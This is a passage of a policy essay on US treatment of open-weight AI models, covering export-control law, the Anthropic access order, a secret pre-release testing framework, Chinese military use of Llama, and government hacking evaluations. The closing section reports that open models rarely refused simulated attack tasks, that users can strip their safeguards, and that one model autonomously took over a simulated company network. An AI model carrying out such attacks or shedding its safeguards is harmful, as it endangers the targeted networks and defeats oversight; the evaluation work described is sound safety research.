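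Only the claim of harmlessness contradicts the superweapon view, and only if it means that even the strongest model would give a rival state no decisive advantage. None of the officials here has said that. A model could be harmless in the sense that it doesn't help terrorists make a virus, and still give a rival army a great advantage.

The Action Plan comes closest, because it lets the developer decide and makes no exception for a model that could change the balance of power. Someone who expected such a model soon would probably not leave that choice to a company, and NTIA had carefully kept the option of restricting future models. But Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio may have thought an exception unnecessary, since companies rarely give away their most valuable product. They were also writing a plan to remove regulations, and a new limit on publishing would have fitted badly with the rest of it.

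## What has the US government done when it could restrict a model?

The US government has restricted closed models, but it doesn't appear to have ever stopped an American company from publishing a model's weights. This seems backwards, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not one whose weights have been published. The law on published information explains much of this difference, but not why officials exempted open-weight models from a voluntary testing program.

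| Date | What the government did | Effect on closed models | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters of the strongest models' weights would need a license | None |
| May 2025 | Withdrew the rule | The requirement ended before companies had to comply | None |
| June 12, 2026 | Ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two models | Anthropic shut both off worldwide until July 1 | None |
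| August 4, 2026 | Presented a voluntary testing framework | Developers can submit models for up to 30 days before release | Exempt |

### How export controls treat a published file

The main law behind export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2026) considers it central to the dispute over AI, because American technology can strengthen both US forces and their adversaries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The bureau keeps a public list of controlled items, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a license for a particular product.

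Export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law may treat this as an export to China. Weights fit these rules fairly well, because whoever receives the file can run the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as a transfer of technology.

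Section 734.7 of Commerce's export regulations exempts technology and software once their owner has made them available to the public without limits on further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it would have needed a license to send the weights privately to a Chinese military-intelligence unit. Once OpenAI posted the weights publicly, the unit could download them and OpenAI needed no license.

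The exclusion protects free access to information, and controlling something that anyone can already get would achieve little. But Commerce wrote the exclusion and has made exceptions to it. It still controls some published encryption software and certain files used to 3D-print guns. The gun files are a fairly close precedent for weights, since anyone can copy either one and run it on a machine. Commerce could try to add an exception for weights, though someone would almost certainly challenge it in court.

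### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first US export control written specifically for model weights. The rule dealt mostly with chips and limited how many each country could buy. It also added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a license to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 close partners.

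The entry did not cover published weights. Commerce judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. The entry also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, since a rival could download the open model instead.

The exclusion made little difference at the time. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, well under half the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released later that year, was further below it. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s, each of which can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the usual precision, so even at full speed the total would be less than 10²⁵.

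But Commerce set no upper limit on the exclusion. A company could have trained a model with a hundred times the threshold computing power and published it without a license, and the release would also have freed every weaker closed model from the control. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the controls reached only a narrow class of models and left most open development alone. The lack of a limit would have been a serious flaw in a permanent rule, but it is easier to defend in a first attempt. Commerce could have changed the rule when open models got stronger, provided it acted before a developer published a model it wanted to stop.

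Trump's Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended friendly countries by limiting chip sales. The department seems to have dropped the control on weights because it was part of an unpopular rule, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what Trump's officials thought about closed weights. It is even weaker evidence of their view of published weights, which the rule never covered.

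### Congress and the free-speech objection

Some members of Congress wanted to give Commerce clearer powers. According to the American Action Forum, Commerce could restrict sales of advanced chips but lacked a clear legal framework for controlling exports of AI systems or foreigners' rental of American chips over the internet. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and colleagues from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act to fill part of this gap. It would have given Commerce express authority over exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and made open models easier to control. The committee approved it overwhelmingly that month, but the full House never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025.

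That same January, Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who had questioned Zuckerberg about the Llama leak, proposed a much broader measure, a ban on exports of AI technology to China and imports from it. Critics warned that it could make it a crime to publish weights that people in China could download. Congress has not passed the bill.

Any law restricting the publication of model weights would face the objection that publishing them is speech protected by the First Amendment. The best precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled for him, holding that source code was speech and that the government could not require him to get permission before publishing it. The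 court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court could decide. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The First Amendment argument is harder to make for weights than for source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes weights, and nobody can read 117 billion numbers and learn what the developer thinks. But researchers do study weights and publish what they find. Even if weights are speech, judges might uphold a narrow restriction aimed at what the file can do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

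In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, prove that a film was unprotected, and either issue a license or go to court. Applied to model weights, these rules would give officials a short deadline and the burden of proof, which would be hard to meet if the evidence of danger was classified.

### The action against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce used its power to write to a single company, telling Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, unless they were lawful residents under the regulations. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce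 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on July 1, after 19 days.

The legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses concerned it. More seriously, it was unclear whether anyone had exported anything. Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions but never see its weights, design or code. As the Harvard Law Review points out, Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

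Commerce's own rules weaken one possible reply, that access gives away some of the technology because foreign laboratories use the answers for distillation. Under those rules, a company in the United States that gives a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program has not made a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious way to recover part of what the seller kept back.

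A customer sued over Commerce's order on June 23, arguing that access to a hosted model is not an export and that the models' answers are informational materials, which a separate law protects from sanctions. Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had put the models on its control list. The obvious entry was 4E091, which the same administration had scrapped a year earlier.

Under the order, Anthropic needed a license to let a German accountant ask Fable 5 a question, but a Chinese army unit could download all of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia had published eight days earlier, without permission. This is less odd if Commerce was worried about capability, since Anthropic's models were much stronger than Nvidia's. Commerce was willing to stretch the law to stop foreigners from using a strong model, which is some evidence that officials thought access to the best models mattered militarily.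 It backed down within three weeks, which suggests that they weren't sure, or that they wouldn't accept the cost to American business.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticizes the order's premise that the United States can stay ahead by keeping its best models to itself. It is just as critical of the claim that the country cannot risk regulating AI at home because China won't.

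### The testing framework

In early June, shortly before the action against Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It asked officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models, mainly to test their hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would decide which models the framework covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classified both the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage. The White House also decided not to publish the framework itself, although the order did not classify it.

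Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings. Axios reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. A developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access even for the developer's own staff.

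The same people said that the framework excludes open models, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported this in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The framework also explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Read literally, this still allows testing before release, when a test would be most useful.

Companies may have little real choice about taking part in the voluntary process. The Commerce Department had shown in June what it could do to a company whose model worried it, and OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. If that is right, the exemption matters more to open developers than it seems to, because it excuses them from a process that their closed competitors can't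 safely refuse.

### Why exempt open models?

Officials do not appear to have explained the exemption publicly. They may have thought open models were too weak to need testing, since even the best American one was well behind the leading closed models, though the framework already excluded any model that was not state of the art. Nobody had defined "state of the art", so officials may have added the exemption to reassure open developers that they wouldn't have to guess whether the framework covered their models.

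Competition with China gave the administration a reason to explicitly exempt open-weight models from NSA testing. It wanted American open models to catch up with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot was not going to submit its models to the NSA, so a month of testing would have delayed only the Americans. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wanted more American open models after the alarm over Chinese ones.

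Not everyone thinks the exemption serves that aim. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. They gain if their models compete with closed American ones that have to wait a month for review. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, replied in effect that a scheme for cooperating with American developers was never suited to dealing with Kimi K3, and that officials were deciding on the use of Chinese models separately.

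Companies had also been lobbying hard. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others published a letter in favor of open weights. According to an essay in Lawfare, more than 230 other companies and organizations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The version posted by Microsoft (2026) argues that the country's leadership depends on an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector", which is almost purely the general-purpose view. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the secretaries of commerce and the treasury the week before the August briefing.

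The timing is suggestive, but the letter was mainly about Chinese open models. According to Tech Policy Press, the companies were responding to officials who had talked of restricting those models in retaliation for distillation. What Huang asked for is not public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that some open developers even disliked the exemption because they feared customers would prefer closed models that could claim government approval. The campaign probably made officials more reluctant to appear hostile to open weights, but it may not have produced this clause.

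Legal limits explain much less about why the framework leaves out open models. Section 734.7 and the First Amendment would both make it hard to forbid publication, but neither prevents a company from letting the government test its model first. The difficulty of controlling weights after release is no better an explanation, because the framework applies before release. That difficulty is, if anything, the strongest argument for including open models, because nobody can fix a published model if testers later find a serious problem.

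The most likely explanation combines the first two. Officials wanted more American open models and thought these were not yet dangerous enough to slow down. Someone with the superweapon view could have agreed, as long as the strongest models stayed closed.

### Was the exemption reasonable?

Tech Policy Press argues against this, but agrees with the companies that banning open models would be a terrible idea. It says a product can be legal and valuable and still need safety checks. In its view, open models pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use, as closed ones do, so their developers should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

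Defenders worry more about discouraging developers. A Brookings article calls policies that impede open-weight companies the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. Just Security adds that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow China and would push other countries toward Chinese models. These are good arguments against a ban, but they apply much less to a 30-day test that the developer can decline, especially since Meta took ten weeks to publish an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 anyway.

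NTIA's idea of using closed models as an early warning offers a better defense, since the government could wait to test open models until they neared a dangerous ability. But tests of a closed model with its filters on don't show what an attacker could do by fine-tuning an open one. OpenAI did that fine-tuning itself for gpt-oss, though a small open developer may lack the money or expertise.

The secrecy is harder to defend than the exemption. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but none to hide how the program works. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the arrangement might be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency in charge and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER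 Act, a bipartisan bill that would do this. The secrecy is a particular problem for open developers, because a company that spends months training a model it plans to publish can't find out whether the exemption will still apply when it finishes.

### Since August

The exemption soon looked temporary. On August 5, the day after the briefing, Mitchell reported that officials had told companies they were considering an extension to open models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing an extension that would cover open models once they reached the frontier. Two weeks later, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA can access a published model without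 the developer's help, so the remark matters for open developers only if it referred to access before release.

The government does not appear to have publicly extended the framework by early December. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). CBS News confirmed on September 10 that the White House had not done so (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October Conner wrote that there was still no public answer on which models the framework covered, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Officials could have extended the framework and told only the companies concerned.

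An extension might also have made no practical difference yet. Under the usual meaning of "frontier", even Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October, would probably not have qualified, because it trailed the best closed American models by a wide margin. Software companies were still nervous. On December 2 their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

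### Where could controls still work?

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint has to be something users still need after downloading the weights and that only a few companies supply. Chips are the clearest example, at least for the largest models.

A Chinese company can avoid the chip controls by renting American processors over the internet, and American Action Forum reports that Chinese entities have done so. Because the Commerce Department treats cloud computing as a service, it can't easily stop a foreign customer from running a downloaded model on an American company's machines. New legislation on cloud access could make the chip controls more effective without restricting the publication of models, but it would do little about small models such as gpt-oss-20b, which run on a laptop.

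The government could also act before publication, while a single company still holds the file. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run technology it controls. A ban would first need a threshold. A limit on training calculations, like the one in the Diffusion Rule, is easy to check but measures danger badly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A limit based on tests would measure danger more directly, but officials would have to test each model and update the tests often.

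The government would then have to decide whom to punish. A dozen or so American developers are easy to find. The government could also punish websites that host the files and cloud companies that run them, but a ban that covered them would affect every customer who had built a product on an open model. Individual users could keep their copies on a hard drive. These penalties would not bind a developer in Hangzhou or Paris, so Americans could still download a foreign model unless the government blocked that too.

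Requiring a license only for foreign recipients would be milder in theory. But a separate Just Security article on software exports points out that developers would have to check who each customer was, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. Such a license would also do little about misuse at home. The article recommends judging each model separately, which would let most releases go ahead and concentrate the legal fight on the few models that might justify it. Officials would need to see those models before release, however, and as far as is publicly known, open developers aren't asked to show them under the August framework.

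## What did China's military and laboratories gain from American weights?

Chinese military researchers built several experimental systems on Meta's Llama models in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese companies copied much of Llama's design. Most of them could probably have managed without Meta's weights, with a delay of a few months. Since early 2025, the Chinese military has mostly sought Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, as far as public records show.

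### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) brought it wide attention in November 2024, but its makers had described it that June in a Chinese defense journal. Two of the paper's six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the top research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Three were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one was at Minzu University.

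Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which means learning about foreign forces from public material such as news and websites. In the abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, they say that existing language models invent too much to be used directly for this work. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogue records that they had collected online.

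Reuters identified the model as Llama 2, but it was probably the first Llama. The abstract uses the name "LLaMA-13B", with the capitalization Meta used for the first generation. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also links the model to Llama 2, but its description of a model trained on one trillion word fragments and introduced in February 2023 fits only the first Llama. Someone leaked that model in 2023, so the standard example of an army using published American weights may actually involve leaked weights.

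Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with only one other model, Vicuna-13B, which American academics had made from the same Llama model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. A chatbot can score higher by picking up the phrasing of military texts, without getting more facts right.

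Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes two of the team's examples. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. An analyst could find that kind of information on the laboratory's website. ChatBIT also explained more fully than Vicuna did how to measure a weapon's contribution to combat power.

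Reuters also reported that ChatBIT beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, which made ChatBIT sound close to the frontier. Cheung's account shows that the 90% figure was a doubtful claim about Vicuna, a model that was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of word fragments used to train most models. Fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, so the comparison is unfair, but she was right to question what the team had achieved. The paper does not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and it describes strategic planning and command decisions as future uses. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. On this evidence, it was a modest research prototype. Cheung told Reuters it was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts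 were systematically trying to exploit open models, Meta's in particular, which is a claim about intent.

### A ban that only Americans had to obey

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized. Its terms prohibited using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". RSIS (2025), an international studies school in Singapore, notes that the Llama 3 policy also ruled out military use.

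The first difficulty in enforcing such a ban is usually finding out who broke it. In this case the researchers had published their names and employers in a journal, but Meta still could not disable their copy or expect a Chinese court to stop the army. If the team had used the leaked Llama, it might never have agreed to Meta's terms.

The ban was a much bigger obstacle for American defense contractors, because Meta could sue them. Days after the Reuters story, Meta exempted them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that US agencies working on defense and national security could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Gizmodo pointed out that Meta was departing from its own policy. Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's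 *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

Clegg gave several examples of what the contractors were doing:

- Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could find faults sooner and get planes flying again.
- Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data.
- Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses.
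- IBM was installing it in security agencies' own data centers.

*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Scale AI based its version, Defense Llama, on Llama 3. Meta had already invested in Scale AI (Fortune, 2024). These are a seller's descriptions, and Clegg gave no figures for how well any of the systems worked. Still, the Chinese and American militaries both wanted help with planning and with reading large amounts of text, and both could get it by fine-tuning Meta's models.

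A Meta spokesperson also told Reuters that the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant because China was investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States in AI. The model was outdated, at about 16 months old when the paper came out. But an old model can still summarize documents, and the size of China's budget doesn't show whether Llama helped. Meta's better argument, which Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) also reports, was that many other open models were available, including Chinese ones.

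### Other military projects

Cheung found two more projects in China's arms industry. Researchers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in simulated air combat to plan the jamming of enemy radar. Llama chose the overall settings, and a second program, trained by trial and error, made the rapid adjustments. The combination raised the jamming program's scores by about 25–31%. The result is more impressive than ChatBIT's, but it comes from a simulation. At NORINCO, a state weapons maker, researchers explored using the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 to direct virtual soldiers in training exercises. Cheung also describes police in the city of Yueqing studying Llama-based models for tasks such as summarizing incident reports.

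The widest survey of military intelligence projects is by Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, for the security company Recorded Future. She went through patent applications, research papers and purchasing records. Four of the applications, all filed in late 2024, show what the inventors had to choose from:

| Applicant | Purpose | American models named | Chinese models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Science, systems engineering institute | Summarizing intelligence | Llama, GPT-4, Claude | ChatGLM, ERNIE, Qwen-VL |
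| National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images | Llama 2, Code Llama | None reported |
| NORINCO's research academy | Supporting every stage of intelligence work | None reported | ChatGLM |
| Academy of Military Science, information research center | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama | ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

The last application is the most informative because its first-named inventor, Geng Guotong, co-wrote the ChatBIT paper. Six months after that paper, he listed Llama as one of several options, which suggests that he found it convenient but didn't depend on it. NORINCO's plan, the most ambitious of the four, was based on ChatGLM, a model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. The satellite project is better evidence of reliance on Meta, although it used versions of Llama with only 7 billion weights, which were easy to replace.

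A model's name in a patent application doesn't prove that anyone built the system, let alone that soldiers use it. Haver warns that organizations developing or selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.

The PLA has also drawn on American models whose weights are private. One PLA institute filed a patent application that discusses fine-tuning GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's interface. In July, Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defense. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, considers the distillation of Western models important to Chinese AI but not decisive. The Republican chairmen behind a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) go further, attributing much of China's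 apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right and those models were mostly closed, Chinese laboratories may have learned more from answers obtained through American services than from downloaded weights.

### The move to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. The PLA seems to have adopted them within weeks. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in purchasing documents from the PLA and the defense industry, though she counted some documents more than once. She found far fewer references to ChatGLM or Qwen.

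Later surveys found the same preference. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. That month *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of purchasing documents over six months that explicitly specified tools based on DeepSeek. These numbers are small compared with the around 25,000 notices posted on the PLA's purchasing site each day. CNAS (2026) reports that a PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

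None of these three accounts mentions a PLA tender for Llama or gpt-oss. Part of the reason is political. Cheung and Lau describe a drive for "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning control over one's own AI without relying on Western technology. An army that wants this has reason to prefer a Chinese model even if an American one is slightly better.

Some Chinese units may be using gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open anyway. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish research one to two years after it is done, so a project that began with gpt-oss in August 2025 might only now be appearing in print. A unit that only installed the model would have no need to publish.

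### What Chinese companies took from Llama

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Some started from Meta's weights, and others copied only the design and trained their own. Only the first approach requires a company to publish its weights, since a design can be copied from a published description.

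The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project added Chinese characters and words to the first Llama's vocabulary and trained the model further on Chinese text, because Meta had trained it on very little Chinese. Starting from Meta's weights saved the project the cost of the original training. But the original model was mostly English, and Chinese companies soon offered models trained on plenty of Chinese from the start.

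The startup 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, trained its Yi model from scratch in 2023 but followed Llama's architecture so closely that critics called it a lookalike. Alibaba and DeepSeek acknowledged in the technical reports on their first language models that they had also followed Llama's approach. Copying a proven design saves a laboratory many failed experiments and lets it run the new model on software written for Llama with little change.

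Meta could not have kept Llama's design secret by withholding the weights, because it described the design in a paper in February 2023. The main components were older, and one came from China. Llama keeps track of word order with rotary position embedding, a technique that researchers at a company in Shenzhen introduced in 2021.

DeepSeek's "distilled Llamas" are American models that gained skill from a Chinese one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare most of about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned six smaller models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek reported that the version based on a 32-billion-weight Qwen solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, and the one based on a 70-billion-weight Llama solved 70%. The two were about equal on several other tests. So by early 2025 a Chinese developer could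 replace Llama with a domestic model less than half its size and lose almost no performance.

Other developers had begun switching too. By mid-2025 they had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen and about 27,000 on Llama, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

### The whistleblower's claims

On April 9, 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had helped China in AI. In her written testimony, Wynn-Williams (2025) claimed that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek, and that there was a "straight line" from the briefings Meta began giving the Chinese Communist Party in 2015 to China's military use of Llama.

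The first claim is partly true. DeepSeek's first language model borrowed from Llama's design, and two of the distilled models were built from Llama models. But the testimony contains no technical evidence, and "significantly" is hard to defend for the models that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch on a substantially different design, then built R1 on V3.

The second claim is much weaker. Wynn-Williams left the company in 2017, more than five years before the first Llama existed, and The Irish Times (2025) reported that she gave no details or personal experience to support the link. The researchers who built ChatBIT also needed only the model file, which anyone could download in 2023, and not a briefing from 2015. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". Her other allegations, about censorship tools and access to user data, could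 be true even if these claims about Llama are wrong.

### What would they have used instead?

One way to estimate how much the weights helped is to estimate how long each user would otherwise have had to wait for a similar Chinese model. The table bases these waits on release dates, and which Chinese model counts as similar is a matter of judgment.

| User | American model | Chinese substitute | Approximate wait |
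|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT's authors | First Llama, 13 billion weights (February 2023) | Baichuan-13B (July 2023) | 5 months |
| NORINCO's simulation researchers | Llama 2, 70 billion weights (July 2023) | Qwen-72B (November 2023) | 4 months |
| Anyone who wanted the strongest open model in late 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights (July 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) or DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 2 to 5 months |
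| A programmer today | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | None |

The real delays would probably have been shorter. The ChatBIT paper came out eleven months after Baichuan-13B, so the researchers could have used that model instead of Llama and perhaps finished at about the same time. They might also have got a better result, since Cheung reports that Chinese researchers complained about how little Chinese text Llama was trained on.

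Meta's release offered the most in the third row. Alibaba described Qwen2.5-72B as competitive with the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, and it was far cheaper to run, but the Llama may still have been better at some tasks. Yet none of the military projects that Cheung and Haver describe is reported to have used the largest Llama. Where they specify a size, the Llamas have between 7 and 70 billion weights. A unit with enough processors could have used the largest one secretly, but the known projects needed a small model that was cheap to fine-tune.

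A weakness of this method is that it assumes Baichuan and Qwen would have appeared on the same dates if Meta had published nothing, although their makers learned from Llama too. Chinese engineers could examine the model, fine-tune it and measure their own work against it, and they may have learned things that weren't in Meta's paper. Ding and Dafoe's theory suggests that this kind of experience matters because it increases the number of people who can put a technology to use. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Llama probably brought the Chinese models forward by months rather than years, since much of its design was already public and DeepSeek quickly moved on to its own. This is a guess, but even a few months across a whole industry would be worth more to China than ChatBIT was.

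The record is good evidence that Llama gave the PLA little, but it is much weaker evidence about what a future model might give it. Since Chinese laboratories began to compete seriously, no American company has published a model that they couldn't match for years, so the record also can't show what would happen after such a release.

American chips have been harder to replace. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 to China in 2022. In 2025 Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at the PLA's defense technology university and seven other military-linked universities mentioned using the A100. Only 15 cited Huawei's competing chips. A senior colonel at the defense technology university had told Reuters in 2024 that the American restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree". By contrast, the PLA began using DeepSeek within weeks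 of R1's release. This difference supports the decision by officials of both administrations to restrict chips but not published weights.

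## How much do open weights help attackers and defenders?

By mid-2026 the best open-weight models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and one had taken over a small simulated company network without human help. Defenders use the same models, and it isn't clear which side gains more. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, but the case for caution is stronger because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software fix. Recent American releases have probably added little to either danger, mainly because people could already download better Chinese models.

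### How far behind are open models at hacking?

Nobody can monitor a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards. They may not need to, because recent open models rarely refused when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told them to attack its practice systems. The danger therefore depends mostly on how well the models can hack.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. The first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen need only a general technical background, while eight would normally take someone with more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched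 Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The second part used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two parts. In AISI's unpublished tests of models from 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

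DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on long attacks, so the headline figure applies to the best open model rather than to open models in general.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts it in a similar range but finds it less reliable. Across all subjects, however, CAISI (2026) compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier, in December 2025. Similarly, DeepSeek's model was eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI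 evaluation*, but only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. Open models may be gaining hacking skill sooner than general ability.

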